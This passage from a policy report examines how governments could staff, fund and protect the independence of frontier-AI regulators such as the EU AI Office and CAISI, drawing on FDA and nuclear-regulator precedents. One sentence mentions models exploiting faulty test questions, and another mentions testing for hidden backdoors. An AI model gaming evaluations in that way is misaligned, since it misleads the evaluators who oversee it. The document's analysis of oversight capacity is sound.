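A company may also feel free to break the rules until it receives its first warning. If a developer is sure that its first breach will bring only a letter, its expected penalty for that breach is close to zero. This is tolerable when the breach is a late report, but much more dangerous when it is a failure to protect a model's weights, because the developer cannot undo a theft after receiving a warning. A regulator can address this by announcing in advance that it will fine certain breaches on the first offence.

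The regulator may not dare to use the penalties at the top of the pyramid. Withdrawing a widely used model could disrupt hospitals, banks and thousands of smaller businesses that had done nothing wrong. It could also cause a diplomatic dispute. ABC News notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have already annoyed President Trump.

Developers can make the same assessment. Suppose exclusion from the EU market would cost a developer €2 billion, but the developer thinks there is only a 1% chance that the Commission would exclude it. The threat adds €20 million to its expected penalty. A €300 million fine that it considers 10% likely adds €30 million, so the fine deters more even though it is smaller.

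Governments sometimes use severe sanctions. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users. But those models were new, so fewer customers probably depended on them than on an established product. The longer an authority waits, the more a withdrawal is likely to harm users, and the less credible the threat of one becomes.

An authority can make its threats more credible by choosing narrower sanctions. It could stop a developer from accepting new customers, switch off one dangerous function, or block the next release while leaving existing services alone. It could also require banks and hospitals to keep a second supplier ready, so that withdrawing a model would not stop their work. None of these measures can stop people from using copies of published weights, so in those cases the authority would have to rely mainly on fining the developer.

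## The staff, expertise and access that regulators need

Regulatory capacity includes legal powers and the staff, expertise, access, equipment and money to use them. New York City had legal powers over hiring tools, but they did little good because it lacked people who could recognise a faulty audit.

### What each regime needs most

| Part of capacity | What the regulator uses it for | Regime that needs it most |
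|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Designing tests and noticing what a developer left out | Approval |
| Sector knowledge | Deciding which errors matter to patients, passengers or borrowers | Standards |
| Legal staff | Running investigations, writing orders and defending them in court | Inspection |
| Model access | Running its own tests, sometimes with safeguards off | Approval |
| Computing power | Repeating tests often enough to find uncommon failures | Approval |
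| Secure facilities | Protecting model weights, trade secrets and classified tests | Approval |

A regime that relies on private audits needs less of almost every resource, but the government still has to employ enough experts to check the auditors.

A regulator that lacks staff, expertise or access can seldom make up for it with more of the other two. Forty excellent testers without access to a model can only read the developer's report. The European Commission was close to that position in May 2026, when it could examine the newest models only if developers offered them. OpenAI had said it intended to share GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to share Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). The Commission's spokesman could not yet say which EU body would receive OpenAI's model. Anthropic later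 offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Since August, the AI Office has been able to demand access.

Access can also fail to reach the part of a government that needs it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, found that the US agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still could not use Mythos weeks after its release, although the agency had to prepare for the model's hacking ability.

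Secure facilities matter most for tests that involve weapons. No developer can match the US government's classified intelligence and in-house experts on biological and nuclear weapons. But Khan points out in a commentary on OpenAI's plan that using them to test AI models requires security clearances and data-sharing arrangements between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form. A biologist cannot see the test without a clearance, and a weapons expert at another agency may not be allowed to see the model.

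### A workload of 30 releases

To illustrate the staff a release gate would need, if developers released 30 frontier models a year and each evaluation took ten specialists six weeks, the evaluations would take 1,800 specialist-weeks a year.

- Work per year: 30 × 10 × 6 = 1,800 person-weeks
- Staff, if each person works 44 weeks a year: 1,800 ÷ 44 ≈ 41 people

One evaluation comes to 60 person-weeks, or about 14 person-months. This is close to the 16 person-months assumed earlier for a full government assessment.

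However, 41 people are enough only if developers space their releases evenly. With some staff on leave or in training, about 35 are at work at any time, which makes three full teams. If releases came at random, more than three models would need review at once about 45% of the time. To have a team ready for every model 97% of the time, the agency would need seven teams, or about 83 people on its payroll. Real releases may be even more uneven than random ones, because developers often respond to a rival's launch with one of their own.

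A shorter deadline raises the peak further. If the law allowed three weeks instead of six, each model would need 20 specialists at once. The total work would stay the same, but the agency would need about 95 people to be ready 97% of the time. This assumes that the agency can finish the work sooner by dividing it among more people, which it cannot do with a study that follows volunteers for five weeks.

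An agency with 83 people instead of 41 would have spare staff in quiet months, and a finance ministry might object to paying for them. The extra 42 people would cost $21 million a year at the $500,000 a head used earlier. In the earlier example, a one-week wait for the review of a valuable model costs society $19 million, so the extra staff would pay for themselves by preventing a little over one week of delay to one such model each year. They could also use the quiet months to improve the tests.

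### The AI Office's staff

The European Commission announced in May 2024 that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, counted about 85 staff that December in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024), of whom around 30 worked on implementing the Act. Commissioner Virkkunen told the Parliament that by mid-2026 the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the unit for AI safety. Most of the staff in that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

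Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly, but all put it at roughly 40 people. Stan gave 36 in late July 2026. Two days later, a Commission official gave 38, out of 145 in the whole office, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). In September, the New York Times gave about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Staff turnover, rounding and different treatment of temporary staff could explain the differences.

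The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, a figure easily confused with the first 38. Soares reports that these posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is safer to count them as planned. ABC News had described them at the end of July as an expansion already under way. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office had earlier wanted 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement.

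If the 38 people in the safety unit spent half their time on evaluations like those in the example, they would complete about 14 a year, or two or three for each of the five or so leading developers. The EU has no release gate, so the AI Office can choose which models to examine and does not need a team for every launch. But the unit must also handle incidents, complaints and requests for information, and a single investigation like the one into the Hugging Face breach could occupy much of its staff for months.

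Outside estimates of the staff the office needs are much higher. Voss wanted more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in the two units that handle compliance and safety, which had 72 between them in July 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the research group Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Voss's figure matches the number of staff the Commission had promised for enforcing its law on online platforms, so it is based more on a comparison with another team than on an estimate of the work. Still, the AI Office's duties have grown since he wrote, because the July amendments made it responsible for many AI systems as well as models.

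### Britain, the United States and older regulators

Britain's AI Security Institute is larger, with around 250 staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. About 90 of them were technical, which is more than the 83 people in the example. The institute also does research that a pure testing agency would not, but it has no law to enforce, so it doesn't have to meet legal deadlines or defend fines in court.

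NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on 30 September 2026, gives no headcount for CAISI. It describes six small teams that cover agent security, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier models and partnerships. None was hiring.

All three bodies are far smaller than older American safety regulators. These figures are approximate and date from around 2024, before the FDA's large staff cuts in 2025.

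| Regulator | Staff | Why the total overstates the gap |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | About 45,000 | Most run air traffic control; roughly 1,300 certify aircraft |
| FDA | About 18,000 | Also covers food, cosmetics and tobacco |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | Also covers radioactive materials and waste |

Even the adjusted comparison is rough. Aircraft and reactors have thousands of physical parts and stay in use for decades, and inspectors have to travel to see them. AI testers can run many tests from one office, and there are only a few frontier developers. But AI testers have to invent many of their methods, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators use methods that engineers have already agreed on.

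The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegated employees at the time of the 737 MAX is a closer comparison, with about 45 people. The AI Office's safety unit is about as big, but it supervises several companies. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, where they work every day. That is a useful minimum for AI too, and applying it to five developers would take ten resident evaluators, a quarter of the safety unit.

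### National authorities in the EU

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise AI products on their markets. These authorities can demand a company's data sets and source code, but they need expertise to understand them. Article 70 of the AI Act therefore requires the authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product safety.

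The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* is the official register of each country's contact point for this work. In April 2026, eight months after the deadline, it listed contact points for eight of the 27 member states, and three of those were still awaiting a final national decision. Euronews had reported seven in September 2025.

A country without an entry may still have acted. Germany had no entry in April, but in July its upper house cleared a law that puts the Federal Network Agency in charge of market surveillance of AI, as TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports. The association, whose members sell product testing, wants the agency to build up its capacity quickly. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reports that Denmark had still not named its supervisor on 6 August 2026, four days after rules on chatbots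 and deepfakes began to apply.

Naming an authority also costs less than staffing it. Ireland, which called itself one of the few countries fully ready, divided the work among about 15 authorities. If each hired two AI specialists, Ireland would need about 30, nearly as many as work in the AI Office's safety unit. Kai Zenner, a policy adviser in the European Parliament, said in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical experts to companies that paid more, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, member states have until December 2027 to recruit people to enforce them, but they already have to enforce the bans and some of the transparency rules.

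The Commission can take a country to court for failing to name an authority, but would find it much harder to prove that an authority has too few people who understand AI.

### What CAISI would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated how much money CAISI would need to carry out its tasks under the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and compared this with the funding for two larger versions of the centre.

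A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run core tests on new American and foreign models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and hidden backdoors, write basic standards, and send a few people to international standards bodies. An equipped CAISI would cost up to $84 million. It could test more often and more thoroughly, work closely with the intelligence agencies on foreign AI, and help industry respond to incidents. The larger budget divides up like this:

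| Work | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |

The estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and a full cost of about $350,000 per person. The institute adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing, so about 77% of the budget pays for people. The equipped centre would have roughly 185 staff and the limited one 57, while $15 million would pay for about 33.

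The gate in the example would need 83 evaluators, which is more than the entire staff of the limited centre and almost half the staff of the equipped one. The institute costed a centre that tests models and gives advice. It did not include lawyers to defend a decision to block a model, or spare teams to meet a legal deadline, so giving CAISI the powers Amodei wants could cost more than $84 million.

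Two of the assumptions look optimistic. One is the institute's expectation that most evaluations will last for many years before they need major updates, which would free their designers for other work. This may be true of a test for whether a model leaks private data, but a hacking test becomes much less useful once every new model passes it, and models have improved at hacking very quickly.

The allowance for computing may also be low. It comes to about $5.7 million in the larger budget, or $190,000 for each of 30 models. A single test of 100 hacking tasks, each repeated ten times at $200 of computing per attempt, would cost $200,000 per model. Without the repetition, the centre would learn little about failures that happen only occasionally.

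Salaries could also raise the cost. The institute applies one salary rate to all staff, which it admits is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing with that of Britain's institute, so its total is a reasonable guide to the size of the gap. The White House's 2027 budget request of $27 million is close to the cost of the limited version, but officials prepared it before the release of Mythos.

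### Why hiring is difficult

Extra funding would help less if the agencies could not fill their posts. In 2025 the AI Office advertised lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer. But technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Rigid EU pay scales leave managers little room to offer more to exceptional candidates. Britain's institute, by contrast, can pay above normal civil service rates.

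Pay is only part of the problem, since some researchers accept much less to work in government. Britain's institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. The AI Office also hired from Google, but its recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. Applications for the office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

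Citizenship rules further reduce the number of people regulators can hire. The AI Office can employ only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities. CAISI requires staff to be US citizens and to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Britain's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Security is a good reason to restrict who handles classified tests, but a citizenship rule makes less sense for someone who writes software to run public benchmarks.

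Regulators also compete with one another for staff. At least two people left the AI Office for Britain's institute in 2025, and a researcher from the British institute had earlier joined the AI Office's safety unit. These moves don't reduce the number of experts in government, but the agency that loses one has to find a replacement. A unit of 40 that loses a fifth of its staff each year will have four empty posts on average if each replacement takes six months, and eight if it takes a year. New staff also need time to learn the job.

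Faster recruitment may therefore be the cheapest improvement available. Cutting the time to hire from a year to six months would give this unit four more people without adding any posts.

### Earlier duties that agencies did not carry out

The US government has given agencies AI duties before without making sure they could perform them. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked how well agencies had carried out two executive orders on AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Using public information, they could confirm compliance with fewer than 40% of 45 legal requirements. Nearly half of the agencies examined, including some that demonstrably used machine learning, had not published the required list of their AI uses.

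An agency could have met a requirement without leaving a public trace, so the true figure may be higher than 40%. But publishing a list of where its own staff use AI is among the simplest AI duties an agency can have, and an agency that cannot compile one is unlikely to be ready to evaluate other organizations' models.

Agencies' compliance with this duty has since improved. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and by that December 37 agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI. The Trump administration kept the officers and the lists in 2025. Making a named person responsible for a clear task seems to have helped, though the agencies also had several more years to comply.

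Testing frontier models is much harder, and the old pattern is still visible there. NIST counts seventeen tasks for CAISI in the AI Action Plan, yet at the end of September 2026 none of CAISI's teams had a job opening. NIST notes that the plan only recommends these tasks, so leaving some undone breaks no law.

### Shared experts, loans and AI assistance

The European Union's scientific panel is a shared pool of 60 independent experts who support both the AI Office and national authorities. If each gave 20 working days a year, the panel would supply 240 person-weeks, enough for four of the evaluations in the example. That would cover only a small share of 30 releases, but the panel could be very valuable for short, specialised questions, such as whether a test of virus-building skills is realistic. A small country may need a virologist for only a week each year, too little to justify hiring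 one.

Staff on secondment, lent by another organisation, can start sooner than permanent hires. US agencies can lend employees to one another, and federal law also lets them borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profit organisations. The Institute for Progress considers such loans a stopgap that would not be enough even for a limited CAISI. Someone on a one-year loan who waits four months for a security clearance has only eight months left for classified work, and the agency loses their experience when they leave. Staff lent by AI developers would have the most relevant skills, but they might later return to the company whose model they had judged.

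Regulators can also use AI. According to the Institute for Progress, evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a task or exploited a faulty question. An AI assistant could do much of the first reading. If running tests and reading results take up 40% of an evaluation and an assistant saves three quarters of that time, each evaluation needs 42 person-weeks instead of 60. The agency could then handle 30 releases a year with 29 people instead of 41, before allowing for peaks in workload. But developers also use AI to speed up their work. If they released 45 models a year, the agency would need 43 people even with the assistant.

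The assistant's mistakes are a bigger worry. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and some employees soon told CNN that it invented studies. A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but would have to read the original pages to catch a warning sign that the assistant failed to mention. Using a model from a different developer offers limited protection, since models often fail on the same questions.

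An agency can at least measure how often the assistant misses a problem. It could hide 300 known problems in old test records and ask the assistant to find them. If the assistant found them all, its miss rate would be below 1% by the rule of three, though only for the kinds of problem the agency had thought to hide.

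## Funding and independence

A government can fund its AI evaluators through taxes, a fee for each model a developer submits, or a levy on the whole industry. It can also leave the work to private assessors paid by developers. The choice affects who can put pressure on the evaluators and how well they cope with a sudden rise in work.

Suppose the release gate's 41 evaluators cost $20.5 million a year and review 30 models, and the number of models then doubles.

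| Source of money | Who gains leverage | What happens when the work doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Legislators and the officials who propose the budget | Money stays the same until the next budget, so models wait or get less scrutiny |
| Fee per application | Applicants, if they help to set the fee | Income doubles, but new staff take months to arrive |
| Industry levy | Whoever sets the amount | Income stays the same unless the levy rises with the work |
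| Fees to private assessors | The developer, if it chooses its assessor as Gujarat's factories did | Assessors can raise prices and hire, or rush |

An agency funded only by application fees would have to charge about $683,000 per model. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but the agency's income would depend on how many models were submitted each year. In a year with only 15 models, it would lose half its income and might have to lay off experts it would need again a year later. A reserve reduces this problem. The FDA carries over some of its fees so that it can plan hiring in advance, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank.

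### How fees sped up drug reviews

Until 1992 taxpayers alone paid for American drug reviews, and critics complained that the FDA took too long. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promises to decide most applications by a deadline, and it now aims to decide 90% of them within six months for priority drugs and 10 months for most others. The application fee was $100,000 in 1993, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*. By 2025 it had risen to $4.3 million for an application with clinical data, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

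The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes much of the improvement to the additional reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of funding seemed to matter much more than its source, so taxpayer funding could probably have achieved the same speed if Congress had been willing to provide it.

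Reviews became faster, but GAO also found that the FDA had a smaller share of its funds left for other work, and that the fee programme had contributed to heavier workloads, less training and more departures among reviewers. In more recent budgets, programmes have grown at different rates depending on who pays for them, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) shows.

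| FDA programme | Share from fees, 2026 | Budget, 2021 | Budget, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drugs | 73% | $1,997 million | $2,498 million | +25% |
| Food | 1% | $1,110 million | $1,185 million | +7% |
| Tobacco | 100% | $682 million | $688 million | +1% |

Only the drug programme's income roughly kept up with inflation. Tobacco companies pay for the whole tobacco programme, but its income hardly grew. The food programme, which depends on Congress for funding, has faced sharp criticism for failing to carry out critical safety work and recently lost 89 employees in federal staff cuts, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*.

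Congress tried to stop drug fees from replacing public money by letting the FDA collect them only if public funding stays above a baseline. This protection can hurt other programmes. *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers*, published in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reports FDA employees saying that the agency might have to cut work not funded by fees to spend the required minimum on reviews.

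### Approvals just before a deadline

The deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined over a thousand drugs approved since 1950. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines, approvals did not bunch in the sixth month. Missing its targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees, so it had a strong reason to finish on time. Once a drug was late, approving it quickly no longer helped the agency meet its target.

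Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported in 2008 with Zucker and Avorn that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. The FDA replied that their data contained errors. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but argued that the agency's own records had also missed safety warnings. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets of figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. In these figures, a severe problem means a "black box" warning on the label or withdrawal from the market.

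| Time of approval | Drugs in revised study | Severe problem, original study | Severe problem, revised study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Any other time | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The revised percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so misclassifying a few could change the result. If four of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

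The 2012 study used a larger sample of 337 drugs approved up to 2007. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult to review. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because difficult drugs take longer to review and so more of them reach the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues also got similar results when they compared the drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed.

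Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later re-examined the question in *Time Enough for Safety*, using what they considered cleaner data and more control variables, and found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so he was defending his own agency, but that does not make the objection wrong.

Reviewers may also rush without a formal deadline. In *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (NBER, 2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li found that US drug approvals surge in December and before holidays, and that drugs approved in these surges are associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. They attribute the surges to reviewers wanting to finish pending work before time off. Removing deadlines would therefore not remove all the pressure to finish early.

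There is strong evidence that deadlines bunch decisions together, but the evidence that they make drugs less safe is suggestive and disputed. Even if deadlines do reduce safety, patients may gain more from earlier access to good drugs than they lose from bad approvals. The cautious choice for an AI regulator would be to keep deadlines but not make its income depend on meeting them. It could also allow limited extensions. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the FDA and the drug industry have proposed a one-time extension at the agency's discretion. Khan's suggestion for CAISI is similar.

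### Negotiating with the people who pay

The drug fees give companies the most leverage every five years, when the law comes up for renewal. The biotechnology trade association BIO (2026) notes that the FDA will lose the power to collect the fees if Congress does not renew the law by 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency and the industry negotiate what the FDA will do with the money. They held 70 closed meetings between September 2015 and January 2016 alone, according to POGO, a watchdog group.

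The public can attend separate meetings, but the FDA mostly uses these to listen. In *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026) found that 45 of 54 attendees in the latest completed round had ties to drug companies. Many came from patient groups, which can represent patients sincerely even with industry funding, but the meetings did little to balance the private negotiations.

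The current talks show that companies can bargain over the terms on which they fund their regulator. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that in February industry negotiators questioned why payroll spending had risen in a year when the FDA cut staff. BioCentury (2026) reported that by April they appeared to have turned a proposed $10 million penalty for first testing a drug on people abroad into a $2 million discount for doing so in the United States. The dispute over the penalty was about industrial policy, so it does not show that the industry weakened safety rules.

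### Nuclear power: licensees pay, Congress decides

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also gets most of its money from the companies it supervises, but without a similar negotiation. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from them, with some exceptions. The commission bills a company by the hour for work on its licence or application, and spreads most of the remaining cost across licensees as annual fees. Congress sets the commission's budget, and the fees repay the Treasury.

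Hourly billing covers the cost of an unusually long review, but it gives applicants a reason to oppose further questions. At $300 an hour, a question that takes 2,000 hours to settle costs the applicant $600,000. A start-up might struggle to pay that, while a few weeks of delay would usually matter much more to a frontier AI developer than the bill.

The annual fees have a different weakness, which is that each reactor's share rises when others close. If 100 reactors share a cost of $500 million, each pays $5 million. If 20 close and the commission's costs stay the same, each remaining reactor pays $6.25 million, although it needs no more supervision. The 2019 law limits this by capping the annual fee for reactors. It also has taxpayers pay for developing rules for advanced reactors, since existing operators should not have to fund preparations for their future competitors. An AI regulator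 would also have to settle who should pay for tests of abilities that no model has yet.

### CAISI's year

CAISI depends on appropriations, which adjust slowly, as 2026 showed. Congress allocated it $10 million for the year, out of $1.85 billion for its parent agency, NIST, according to a letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its allies. The $10 million is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, ABC News reports. A government technology fund is lending CAISI another $10 million over two years.

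For 2027 the White House asked for $17 million more for CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the new total at $28 million, up from $11 million. The $27 million mentioned earlier adds the same increase to a base of $10 million. The request would also cut the budget of NIST, which houses CAISI, by 28%, not counting projects chosen by members of Congress. Even $28 million is a third of the $84 million that an equipped CAISI could cost.

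In June the House science committee advanced a bill to give CAISI a basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most a House spending ceiling allowed. The 2027 budget year began in October, but a draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) shows that the committee was still preparing its version of the relevant spending bill on 12 November, about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

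#### Directors, reports and the White House

CAISI's independence came under strain in the same months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, ABC News and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describe these events:

- **April:** The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and the administration's hostility to that company was reportedly part of the reason. Around the same time, the Commerce Secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI.
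- **May:** The Commerce Department took down part of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.
- **June:** The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its evaluations.
- **Later in the year:** The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST became acting director as well.
- **October:** The White House reportedly planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials, who would report to the two officials from April.
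- **November:** Two former government officials said that CAISI staff had received a request to report informally to a White House office.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings, perhaps to please technology companies. The removal of Burns supports this concern because it suggests that a candidate's former employer mattered more than expertise.

Others think CAISI, which previously had little influence or money, could gain both by working closer to the president. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted them in June, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why CAISI's leaders should be closer to decision-makers.

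Both accounts could be partly right. The need for coordination could reasonably explain the new reporting line, but not why CAISI stopped publishing, since staff can advise the White House and still release their results. Secrecy may be justified for details that would help hackers, but CAISI's earlier reports also warned businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Republican Senator Ted Budd used that example in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). While both the evaluations and the government's framework for releases remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has more influence or less freedom. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the administration would be good evidence of CAISI's independence.

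### How companies capture a regulator

Political control differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public, because an administration can use a regulator against a company as well as for it. Capture can happen without bribery, and it can happen in several ways that need different safeguards.

| Channel | How it works | Safeguard | Main weakness of the safeguard |
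|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies bargain over the regulator's budget | A law fixes what companies pay, whatever the regulator decides | Companies can lobby to change the law |
| Jobs | Staff hope to work for a company they judge | A cooling-off period before they may join it | Fewer experts apply |
| Information | The regulator knows only what companies tell it | A legal right of access, and published test methods | Developers may train models to pass published tests |
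| Standards | Companies help to write the rules they must meet | Officials decide the pass mark and publish who took part | Officials may not understand the technical choices |

Staff often move between drug regulators and industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study in which 15 of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs later worked for or advised drug companies. This does not show that any of the 15 had been lenient. A reviewer who wants an industry job might be lenient with a possible employer, but might equally try to impress it with careful work.

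An unpaid cooling-off period would make it even harder for AI regulators to recruit, but a paid one need not be expensive. If a unit of 40 loses eight people a year and half of them want to join developers, paying those four for six months at an annual salary of $195,200 would cost about $390,000. Refusing to hire anyone from a developer would be a worse solution. It would reduce one risk of capture but increase another, because a regulator without people who have built frontier models has to rely more on what companies tell it.

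Publishing test methods gives a regulator more information, because outside experts can point out when a test is too easy. The regulator can still keep the test questions secret. In the 737 MAX case, however, the FAA's main problem was that it did not learn of an important change. Having its own staff watch the flight tests and ask about them would have helped more than publishing its methods.

Fixed terms and judicial review mainly protect regulators from politicians. A director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for misconduct, would have less to fear from publishing an unwelcome result. But this depends on whether the protection holds. Nuclear commissioners have five-year terms, yet President Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, years before his term was due to end.

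A court can make an agency show evidence for a decision, which would help a developer whose model an official had blocked out of spite. Courts are less useful against capture. A company whose model is blocked has a reason to sue, while a member of the public who might suffer from a lenient approval may not know about it or have the right to challenge it. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons for approvals as well as refusals would partly correct this imbalance.

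### Could developers fund a regulator without controlling it?

If five developers split the $84 million cost of an equipped CAISI equally, each would pay $16.8 million, or 0.17% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers share the cost of state oversight. Developers can afford this, but it is less clear whether funding the regulator would give them power over it.

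The FDA's drug fees show the risk of industry funding whose terms the payers renegotiate every few years. Its tobacco fees pay for the entire tobacco programme, but the law that authorises them does not expire, so the FDA does not need a new agreement with tobacco companies to keep that income. The drawback is that tobacco fees were almost flat between 2021 and 2026, while the drug programme's fee income rose by 39%.

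A levy on AI developers could avoid both problems if its formula were written into law. For example, developers could together pay $60 million a year plus $800,000 for each frontier model they release. This would raise $84 million in a year with 30 releases and $108 million in a year with 60. Both amounts would also have to rise with inflation. Developers would owe the money whether or not the regulator approved their models or met its deadlines.

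The small number of payers is a more serious problem for AI than for drugs or tobacco. If one of the five developers left the market or fell below the threshold, the regulator would lose up to a fifth of its income unless the other four paid $21 million each instead of $16.8 million. A developer could threaten to leave, though few would give up a market as large as the United States to avoid such a small charge. A reserve equal to one year's spending would give Congress time to change the formula before the regulator had to dismiss staff.

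With these provisions, it is reasonable to claim that developers could pay for the regulator without controlling it through their funding. Developers would still know more than the regulator about their models and could still offer its staff better-paid jobs. A levy also wouldn't automatically free the regulator from control by politicians. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the FDA needs authority from annual spending laws to collect and use its fees. If CAISI's levy worked the same way, Congress could prevent CAISI from spending money that developers had already paid.
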